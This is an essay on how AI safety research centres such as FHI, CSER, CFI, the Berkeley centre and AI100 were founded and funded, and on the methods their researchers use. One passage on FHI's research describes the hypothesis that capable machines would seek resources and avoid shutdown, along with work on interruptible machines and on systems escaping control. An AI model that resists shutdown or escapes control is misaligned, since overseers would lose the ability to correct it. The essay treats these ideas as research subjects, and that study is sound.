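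Winning funding for such a centre and starting it also take a good deal of work. Price said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that a proposal combining four universities "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". After the award in December 2015, CFI first had to find an executive director, who was due to start the following October. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most research posts to begin in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement.

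Founders can still win a grant like this. In its 2025 competition, the Leverhulme Trust awarded £10 million over ten years to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which Durham University leads. Its partners are the universities of York, Edinburgh and Amsterdam and Duke University in North Carolina. Each institution takes one major theme, and Edinburgh's is decisions, including how military targeting combines human judgement with information from machines. The partners will exchange research fellows, which may make small groups less isolated.

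Durham's success is less encouraging for someone who wants to study the distant future of AI. Louise Amoore, the director, is a geographer, and the centre will study how people should live with algorithms that already affect war, work and public life. The Trust created only three centres in that year's competition, which was presumably open to proposals on any subject. CFI won with a mix of near-term and long-run topics. A proposal solely about machines far more capable than today's would have to persuade judges who may never have considered such machines.

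The long grant also delays the problem of renewal rather than solving it. All the projects depend on the same money, so they can all lose it at once. CFI's founders knew this and planned from the start to raise longer-lasting funds. If the grant's ten years ran from the launch in October 2016, they have now ended. CFI continues as part of the larger Cambridge institute that absorbed it.

### A laboratory around one professor

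Russell did not think his Leverhulme money was enough to found a centre. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the American military's research agency, but had already committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records that he did not intend to announce a centre without substantial new funding, whereas CSER's founders had announced theirs without it. Open Philanthropy then recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year.

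The founders already had students and laboratories. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Among the other founders, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were computer scientists at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths studied psychology and cognitive science there. Their proposed topics included how a machine could infer from text and video what people value, and how it should act on a goal such as "health" that its designers can only partly define. Doctoral students in computer science can write dissertations on these questions.

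Open Philanthropy chose to fund a centre because it expected one to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. Its staff had the impression, from an unfinished investigation, that successful efforts to build new fields very often included paying for academic centres. This is weak evidence, because many unsuccessful efforts may have included them too.

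The choice also depended heavily on Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks from advanced AI. A university that wants to copy the Berkeley centre therefore has to find such a person first, and most have nobody with both the reputation and the interest. The new centre would also be vulnerable if that person retired or changed subject.

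The first grant was large, but Russell had estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually roughly $7 million a year. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because such grants are very competitive and guaranteed funding would help Russell recruit. It knew of no other funder likely to provide a substantial sum soon.

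Unusually, Open Philanthropy wrote down the centre's chances of success. It gave a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so the centre would have had to raise more elsewhere or spend the grant quickly to reach that level of spending. Founders could ask a funder for a similar forecast, so that they know what it expects before it decides whether to renew.

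The renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over a further five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The average rose to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the first grant's average but only a third of the $7 million that Russell thought the centre could eventually use. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied. It also meant that the same organisation would supply much of the centre's money for almost a decade.

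### A standing study with no resident researchers

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford has no permanent research team. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist and then president of the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel raised too many questions to settle in one year. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) proposed a study that would revisit them for at least a century and concluded that a university would be its most stable host. He approached Stanford in early 2014, and Stanford accepted that June. He and Mary Horvitz funded the study with a gift, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015).

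A Standing Committee with changing membership oversees the study, and a Stanford professor directs it. Every five years the committee recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year assessing AI and its effects on society, publishes a report and then disbands. Stanford keeps the reports and other records in a public archive, so later panels can check what earlier ones expected.

This form reaches prominent experts who would not leave their jobs to join a centre. The first panel had 17 members from universities, companies and other fields such as law and economics. They met online to choose their topics, drafted much of the text in one day at a conference, and published in September 2016. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, report in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that newspapers and broadcasters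 covered it widely, that it helped shape a series of White House workshops, and that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy. Grosz and Stone were judging their own project, but few centres get as much attention within months of their first publication.

AI100's organisers had expected to spend several years on preparation, but public interest in AI rose so quickly that they shortened the schedule. This left the study panel little time to look beyond familiar topics. Grosz and Stone admit that the panel was less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted. It considered only life in North American cities up to 2030, which left out military uses.

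It also left out most of the long-run questions. Horvitz had listed loss of control over AI systems as a topic to study and had asked what research could make it less likely. But the first panel concentrated on specialised systems and deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. As late as 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". FHI and CSER existed partly because mainstream experts thought this way, and a committee of those experts was unlikely to correct that view.

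The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *AIhub monthly digest*. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the panel. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a newspaper article on the 127-page report, mostly covers effects people can already see, such as fraud with cloned voices and fewer jobs for young workers. A journalist writing for the general public is likely to pick out such findings, so the article may underplay what the panel wrote about the longer term.

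AI100 does have a useful way of finding its mistakes. The 2026 panel answered twelve standing questions and revisited the 2021 panel's predictions. Stanford HAI, the institute that now administers the study, announced a talk by Wooldridge. The announcement, *AI100* (2026), raises the question of why the field's insiders had underestimated how far AI would advance as developers built larger models. A resident centre could cheaply do the same by asking its researchers a fixed set of questions every few years and publishing the answers.

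AI100 publishes a report every five years, which is a long gap when the technology changes so fast. After its first report, it launched the AI Index, which publishes figures on AI research, technical progress and social effects every year. But neither project pays a group of people to work on one hard problem from one report to the next.

### How many researchers £1 million a year employs

A founder can estimate the size of a team from published salaries. The University of Cambridge's 2026 advertisement offers a research associate, who must have a doctorate, between £37,694 and £46,049, with a midpoint of about £41,900. The employer also pays pension contributions and payroll taxes, known as on-costs, and the university may charge overheads for buildings, administration and other shared services. The advertisement gives no figures for on-costs or overheads, so the founder has to assume both.

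If *B* is the yearly budget, *s* the salary, *p* the rate of on-costs and *h* the rate of overheads on staff costs, then the number of researchers is

*N* = *B* / [*s*(1 + *p*)(1 + *h*)].

The table uses an assumed rate of 30 per cent for on-costs and three rates for overheads, which vary more because some charities refuse to pay them and some government funders pay a large share. The last column applies the same 2026 costs to the £0.19 million a year that FHI received from its first grant.

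| Assumed overheads | Yearly cost of one researcher | Researchers on £1 million | Researchers on £0.19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £54,400 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| 50 per cent | £81,600 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 per cent | £108,900 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

On the middle assumption, £1 million a year pays for 12 researchers and nothing else. A centre also needs a director, an administrator, and money for travel, visitors and events. If these cost £200,000, the remaining £800,000 pays for nine researchers, with some left over. CFI planned about ten postdoctoral posts on the same yearly sum, but at 2017 salaries, which were lower.

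As another rough check, the Amlin partnership's £0.9 million paid for four people over three years, or £75,000 per person per year. That is close to the middle row, but salaries were lower in 2013, so a larger share of the money must have gone on overheads, senior pay or other expenses.

FHI's first grant would pay for two or three researchers at 2026 prices. In its early years the institute had three besides its director, but salaries were lower then and it also had EU money. CFI's grant was more than five times as large per year. That difference is much of the reason FHI's staff accepted projects they would not have chosen, and a founder with only £0.19 million a year can expect the same pressure.

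Pay rises can shrink a centre that has a fixed grant. If salaries grow by 3 per cent a year, an annual budget of £1 million that pays for 12.2 researchers in the first year will pay for only 9.4 in the tenth. A centre that starts slowly, as CFI did, may be able to save some of its early money for later if the funder allows it. The Leverhulme Trust awarded Durham £10 million, the same amount Cambridge had won ten years earlier, so Durham's grant will pay for fewer people.

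The same money employs slightly more people if they are junior. Cambridge offers a research assistant without a doctorate between £31,236 and £35,608, and on the middle assumption £1 million would employ 15 of them. But they need supervision, especially in a new subject with few experienced researchers to learn from.

### Matching the form to the circumstances

Founders can seldom choose freely among all five forms, because they lack some of the advantages these require. A computer science professor with a dozen doctoral students can follow Russell, while a philosopher with one generous donor is closer to Bostrom's position in 2005. It makes sense to choose the form that depends least on what the founder lacks. For instance, someone without a senior post should probably avoid announcing a centre early, and someone without allies at other universities has little reason to build a hub and spokes.

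The first host, structure and funding need not be permanent. CSER's staff helped win CFI's funding, and Russell used a small share of a British grant before he had his own centre. A founder could start with a small seed gift, spend a year or two writing proposals at a supportive host institution, and apply for a ten-year grant once there is a team to name in the application. This takes longer, but a failed application would not leave a dozen researchers without jobs.

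| Form | Example | First money | Conditions it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small institute inside a faculty | FHI | £1.3 million over 2006–2012 | One patient donor, a willing faculty, and researchers who mostly fit its discipline | Project grants decide the research, and the host's rules limit hiring |
| Announcement first, money later | CSER | A seed gift from Tallinn | Well-known founders with secure jobs, a friendly host, and someone free to write bids | Years without researchers after a public launch |
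| Hub and spokes on one long grant | CFI; the Durham centre | £10 million over ten years | Senior allies at several universities, and experienced help with a complicated bid | Very small groups in each place, and one end date for all the money |
| Laboratory around one professor | The Berkeley centre | $5.6 million over five years | A senior scientist already committed to the subject, and questions that suit doctoral students | Reliance on one person and one main funder |
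| Standing study with no resident researchers | AI100 | A gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz | A donor who wants regular public assessments of a subject that already has many experts | No sustained research between reports, and panels that share their field's mistakes |

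## How to work on questions that have no established method

A centre with a host and funding still has to decide what its researchers will do each day. Chemistry students learn from their supervisors what makes a good experiment, but nobody could teach FHI's first researchers how to study machines that did not exist. They and their successors borrowed methods from engineering, opinion research, wargaming and animal psychology, and had to find out for themselves how far to trust the results.

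### How FHI took up a topic and let it go

According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers often began by checking whether they could investigate a topic at all. They then looked for a non-trivial result to show that progress was possible and attract other researchers. If the topic seemed important, they tried to turn it into an accepted subject of research. Once enough other people were working on it, they moved on.

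For example, nobody can measure the risk of human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, by experiment, but Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 10,000 each year, a species would have only about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years, which is very roughly how long modern humans have existed. Only survivors can make this calculation, which complicates it, but the upper limit is still strong evidence that people now face more danger from their own activities than from nature. A centre can use that conclusion to choose its topics without knowing the exact risk.

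### From one chapter to *Superintelligence*

FHI's work on AI went through the same steps. While Bostrom was turning his chapter into a book, a study group at the institute discussed the work in progress and wrote its own papers. The group was interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. In January 2011, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and gave attendees an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke there. People who hoped to build AGI could therefore criticise the argument more than three years before the book came out. FHI also hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

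Two early results were general claims about intelligent machines. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to take some of the same steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. Nobody could test these claims on a superintelligent machine, but a philosopher could look for a counterexample and an engineer could try to design a machine that avoided the problem. FHI's researchers later studied whether a machine that only answered questions would be easier to control, and how to build one that people could safely interrupt.

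The institute also published a long criticism of this way of thinking. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that many useful AI systems would not need goals of their own. He thought that a collection of AI services could provide the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks.

FHI never completed the last step of its cycle. Other groups took up technical safety, and GovAI took much of the governance research with it when it left Oxford, but FHI kept working on AI until it closed, as one question led to another. Its researchers realised that a technical solution might not be enough if companies or governments failed to use it, so they turned to governance. Later they asked whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. The first part of this work, from the chapter to the book, took five years, longer than FHI's original three-year term.

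### Technical roadmaps

A roadmap describes what it would take to build a technology that does not yet exist. To write one, researchers define the goal, list the abilities needed to reach it, estimate what each ability requires, and compare those requirements with existing tools. Other researchers can then work on the gaps.

FHI's roadmap for whole brain emulation, which grew out of its 2007 workshop, is an example of dividing a question into parts. Emulating a brain would require scanning it, turning the scans into a computational model and running the model. A microscope engineer and a computational neuroscientist can work on different parts of this without first agreeing whether the whole project is possible. FHI's members later studied the feasibility, ethics and safety of emulation, and their associate Robin Hanson wrote a book about the economy that emulated people might create. Sandberg,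 who co-wrote the roadmap, says that many of the hopes of 2007 had become practical reality by 2023, but an independent neuroscientist's opinion would be better evidence.

Drexler developed a related method called exploratory engineering, which applies standard physics and engineering to machines that nobody can build yet. It gives a lower limit on what future technology could do, because later engineers may find a better design.

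Neither method helps much to predict what people will build, or when. The AI systems that now attract the most attention learned from large amounts of data, and their developers did not have to emulate a brain. In 1997, before he founded FHI, Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg points out that such forecasts depend on an assumption about how much computing the brain does. They can also fail if better algorithms reduce the amount a machine needs.

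### Surveys of AI researchers

Another way to estimate when a technology will arrive is to ask the people who work on it. Survey organisers define a milestone, choose whom to ask and collect a probability or a date from each person. They can repeat the questions every few years to see whether opinion has changed.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three.

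FHI researchers also contributed to the first of a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those from 2016 and 2022. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the fourth survey's design. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in a leading AI journal or at one of five major conferences in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

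The main milestone was the arrival of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which respondents gave this an even chance has moved closer each time:

| Year of survey | Date for an even chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The wording of the question changes the forecast more than eight years of progress in AI. The table gives 2042 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. The date in the table has moved by only 19 years since 2016. The organisers do not know why the gap between the two answers is so large, so anyone who quotes 2042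 as the field's forecast should also quote 2098.

The choice of respondents also matters. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it used to find respondents. In its 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question among people who came to an event at Harvard, though they had chosen to attend and the event took place more than two years after the survey. Half of the forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

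By 2024 the median estimate of the risk in AI Impacts' survey had risen to 10 per cent. However, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, uses a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers to argue that they are not very concerned. Portfolio reports that in what appears to be the same survey, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer in their own words. Both results can be right, because a researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or political manipulation. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

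Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Sandberg says surveys of AI researchers mainly show little consensus, and he doubts that individual or average answers are accurate forecasts. He still thinks the researchers' attitudes are worth recording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an example of this disagreement from 2025. When experts were asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

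Survey organisers can find out who forecasts well by including questions that events will soon settle. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one from spring 2026, which asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, when the record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. That forecast can be checked at the end of the year, though accuracy over eight months is only weak evidence of skill at predicting 2050.

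In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can change their estimates after learning what the others think. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The organisers found some of the experts by asking others to nominate colleagues. Nominations bring in people whom a conference list would miss, but may also bring in friends who already agree with the nominator.

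### Workshops that end in a report

When a question needs knowledge from several professions, a centre can hold a workshop, because a survey gives people little chance to combine what they know. The organisers choose a narrow subject, invite people who each understand part of it and collect their examples and objections. A smaller group then drafts a report, asks the others for comments and publishes it under the names of those who agree to sign.

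*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) grew out of a workshop FHI held on the subject in 2017. Its 26 authors included researchers from FHI and CSER, OpenAI staff, two people from the cybersecurity company Endgame and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The report covers digital, physical and political threats and makes four broad recommendations. It does not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

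Readers can mistake a report with 26 authors for 26 independent opinions, when it is closer to one opinion that all 26 could accept. The organisers also influence the result by choosing the participants. One precaution is to collect everyone's written judgements before the discussion and publish the disagreements that remain at the end.

Reports on misuse can also give attackers ideas. Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for true information that can cause harm, and FHI's researchers advised other organisations on how to handle such information. A centre planning this sort of workshop needs to decide before drafting starts who can remove a dangerous detail.

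### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, the organisers give players roles and goals, describe a starting situation and let them act over several turns. Facilitators decide the consequences and discuss them with the players afterwards. A former official who might say at a workshop that governments would cooperate in a crisis has to decide during the exercise whether to trust a rival who may be about to win.

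Shahar Avin of CSER led a design session at FHI in September 2019 that produced Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) explains that the designers wanted to use such games to educate people, identify important decisions and find gaps in existing research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races to develop AI tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

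These patterns may come from the game's rules. If the designers assume that safety work slows a company down, players will find that racing is dangerous because the rules make it so. *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier FHI paper, used a mathematical model to argue that competitors who expect the winner to take everything may choose haste over caution. The game gives that argument little independent support if its designers already believed it. The designers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the same patterns appeared.

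Another problem is that several people who helped create and run the game also wrote the study of it. And a player who starts a simulated war does not face the consequences of a real one. Role-play is probably best used to find possibilities that a research team has overlooked and can then study in other ways.

### Tests from animal psychology

Psychologists cannot question animals, so they design experiments that let them infer abilities from behaviour. For example, they hide food behind a screen to see whether an animal remembers it. CFI's Animal-AI project adapted such experiments for AI agents, which are programs that choose actions. The researchers rebuild the experiments in a simulated arena, where developers train their agents without knowing the exact tests. The researchers then test each agent on many versions of each task, so that it cannot succeed by learning a single layout, and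 compare its scores with those of animals or children.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the arena and described an early stage of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose tests covered ten categories of animal cognition. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best entrants did much worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity (judging quantities).

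A later paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), compared six agents with children aged 6 to 10. Four of the agents attempted 300 tasks in three versions each. The children also struggled with three groups of tasks, including the numerosity tasks, so the competition's good result on numerosity may partly reflect how hard the children found those tasks.

Unlike role-play, this method lets two teams give their agents the same tests and agree on which did better. A high score is harder to interpret. The project's first paper pointed out that abilities that usually occur together in animals can occur separately in AI. A crow that remembers hidden food probably has other abilities, but a program that passes the same test may have only that one. The results also concern small agents trained to move around an arena, so they reveal little about current systems that mainly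 work with language. Tests such as finding hidden food are also far removed from the question of whether a very capable machine would keep to its makers' intentions.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes researchers conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, explained why readers should seldom accept such a figure as it stands. The experts have calculated how likely the disaster is if their argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. If *X* is the disaster, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it is flawed, then

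*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million from a possible flaw. The possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

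Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical research which suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also discuss Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that produced much of the energy.

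The main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Physicists estimated that one accelerator in the United States had a yearly risk of less than 2 in a billion of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

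The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this and corrected for it. Their new estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always mean the danger was greater.

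Some estimates are far smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist speaking at an FHI conference put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a newer and more powerful accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind any such estimate is higher than that.

The formula matters much less when the original estimate is high. The first row below is the example above, and the other two use invented numbers:

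| Estimate | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Combined risk | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on an unlikely catastrophe | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| Argument that a particular AI system is safe | 1 in a million | 5% | 1% | About 1 in 2,000 | 99.8% |
| General estimate of the risk from AI | 10% | 20% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

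In the last row, allowing for mistakes lowers the risk slightly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The formula is therefore mainly useful for checking overly reassuring claims, such as the claim that a new system has almost no chance of escaping control. It gives no general reason to raise a 10 per cent estimate.

The method's weak point is estimating the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually even harder than estimating the chance of a flaw. Someone who wants a frightening answer can pick a high number. Another objection is that the method might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own reasoning may be wrong. But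 a reader who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one if it does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would quickly disappear, and that if this was wrong, natural collisions would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI research centre might combine a mathematical argument with an experiment by another group, though both could be wrong if they share the same basic assumption.

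### How to tell good work from bad

Where reviewers have no agreed standard, publication in a respected journal may mainly show that a paper resembles others in its discipline, so a centre needs other checks. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing an assessment between two teams. The blue team tries to estimate a risk objectively, the red team tries to show that the danger is real, and they criticise each other's work over several rounds. A centre whose researchers already believe in a danger could reverse the red team's role and pay people to argue that there is none. Drexler's criticism served a similar purpose at FHI, but it came five years after *Superintelligence*.

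Other researchers should also be able to repeat the work. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a new analysis of its 2023 survey along with the code, so that outsiders could look for errors or try different assumptions. Philosophers can do something similar by numbering their premises and saying which ones the conclusion depends on. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of dismissing the whole subject as speculative.

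Rough calculations can help too. If one consideration is a million times larger than another, even a large error will not change which matters more. FHI often used this approach. It works less well when the larger number comes from a long chain of assumptions, since a mistake in any of them could eliminate the difference.

FHI's researchers called an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would radically change the value of a course of action. A paper that introduces one can be important even if the idea is simple. The study of natural extinction qualifies because its result gives people a reason to concentrate on human-made dangers. It makes sense to ask anyone writing a long paper which decision would change if its conclusion were true. If no one can name a decision, the work may still be good philosophy, but it is hard to justify funding it with money meant for reducing risk.

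Even with these checks, researchers need good judgement, and people who have it are hard to hire. Sandberg says that FHI valued insight and intellectual honesty above credentials. Those qualities are easier to recognise in people one agrees with, so it is worth asking outsiders to judge some of the work. Conferences can provide outside critics as well as allies if the organisers invite people who think the subject is misguided.

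### When to drop a topic

A topic can stop being worth pursuing while it still attracts citations and public interest. FHI's papers on human enhancement were widely cited, and the subject was still popular with academics and the public when the institute began to leave it. The institute did so partly because other topics were urgent and partly because, according to Sandberg, the academic debate had settled into several fairly fixed positions. Researchers could keep publishing replies to one another, but a new paper was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

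A small field can still make progress. Few people work on whole brain emulation, but they can compare today's microscopes and models with what the roadmap required. Progress is harder with surveys of when AI will arrive. AI Impacts has collected plenty of new answers, but the gap between its forecasts for two milestones suggests that asking the same questions again would do little to settle the date. Studying why respondents answer the two questions so differently might be more useful.

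Work that stays private for too long is also a warning sign. Sandberg led a programme at FHI on what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve, and most of the programme's results were still in his unpublished book when the institute closed. The results may be excellent, but few people outside FHI could check or use them. Circulating drafts, as Bostrom did in 2011, would have let critics look for mistakes while the institute still had staff to correct them.

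Researchers can drop a topic more easily if they have agreed in advance on what would count as progress. They might give a new topic two years to produce a result that a sceptical outsider finds surprising, or a problem that someone at another institution chooses to work on. If neither happens, the centre can publish what it tried and why it failed, so that the next group doesn't repeat the same approach.

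## Finding, training and keeping researchers

When a centre drops a topic, its researchers have to be able and willing to start another. Such people are hard to find, and few universities train them. A centre also has to persuade them to risk their careers on an unfamiliar subject, and keep them when AI companies want to hire them.

### Why able people stay away

A doctoral student in economics knows roughly how to succeed. Some journals count for more than others, departments advertise lectureships every year, and older economists can write references that a committee will trust. In 2005, someone who wanted to study machines more capable than people had almost none of this, because the subject had no leading journal and no professorships.

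There were also few people qualified to supervise such work. FHI had this problem even after the institute became well known. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the manager of a two-year training programme at FHI collected comments from its members. One had written a master's thesis in mathematics, where a supervisor chose the theorem to prove and a proof was either valid or invalid. At FHI, this person could use any method from any discipline and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going too slowly. Another, one of the few philosophers there, missed having senior people who could advise on philosophy. A student at a university without such an institute would have had even less help.

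### The reputation trap

Some people also avoided the subject because it might make them look foolish. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the topics they wanted CSER to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said the project mattered because this impression might be keeping serious risks from getting enough attention. They decided to use Cambridge's reputation, and their supporters', to make the topics more respectable.

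Price's main example of the problem is cold fusion. In 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear reactions, similar to those in the sun, at close to room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce their results, and most scientists dismissed the idea. In a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, which the later paper reprints, Price argued that the field had fallen into a reputation trap. Scientists outside the field avoid it because taking it seriously would damage their reputations. Those working in it have lost theirs, so few people listen to their evidence. Anyone who asks whether the dismissal was fair also comes under suspicion, which makes a mistake harder to correct.

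Price's argument holds even if cold fusion is not real. He borrows a point from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. How much evidence people should demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Price concludes that scientists should investigate even an unlikely claim if wrongly dismissing it would have very serious consequences. He suggests that a 5 per cent chance that cold fusion is real would be enough to justify investigating it.

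Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a critical reply to the essay, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that the process should produce. Scientists therefore had a better reason for doubt than fear of embarrassment. Price had also bet on two groups that claimed to have working devices. He lost in 2019, when three physicists judged that neither group had shown its effect was more likely than not to be real. The judges were more open to his weaker claim that the field deserved serious attention. By then a Google-funded research programme had looked for the excess heat and failed to find it, though Price was pleased that Google had thought it worth looking.

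The comparison with AI holds up well for a young researcher choosing a career. Price held a Cambridge professorship when he wrote his essay and could survive some ridicule, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in a year has more to lose. Someone in that position could sensibly avoid either subject without examining the arguments.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Cold fusion was a specific claim that laboratories could test, and most that tried in 1989 could not confirm it. The claim that very capable machines might be dangerous had not failed any such test because the machines did not exist, so there was less evidence either for or against it.

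AI safety has also largely escaped the reputation trap, whereas most physicists still doubt cold fusion. Leading machine-learning conferences now accept many safety papers. Google DeepMind even pays someone to study machine consciousness, a subject that a cautious young philosopher might once have avoided.

But respectability does not show that a claim is true. Cold fusion became somewhat more respectable after Google and the US government's energy research agency funded experiments, although nobody had yet produced a version that other laboratories could repeat on demand. So a centre that lends its name to a neglected subject still has to ask whether the subject deserves it. Price and Rees saw this as part of CSER's job, and expected to find that some neglected risks needed no further attention.

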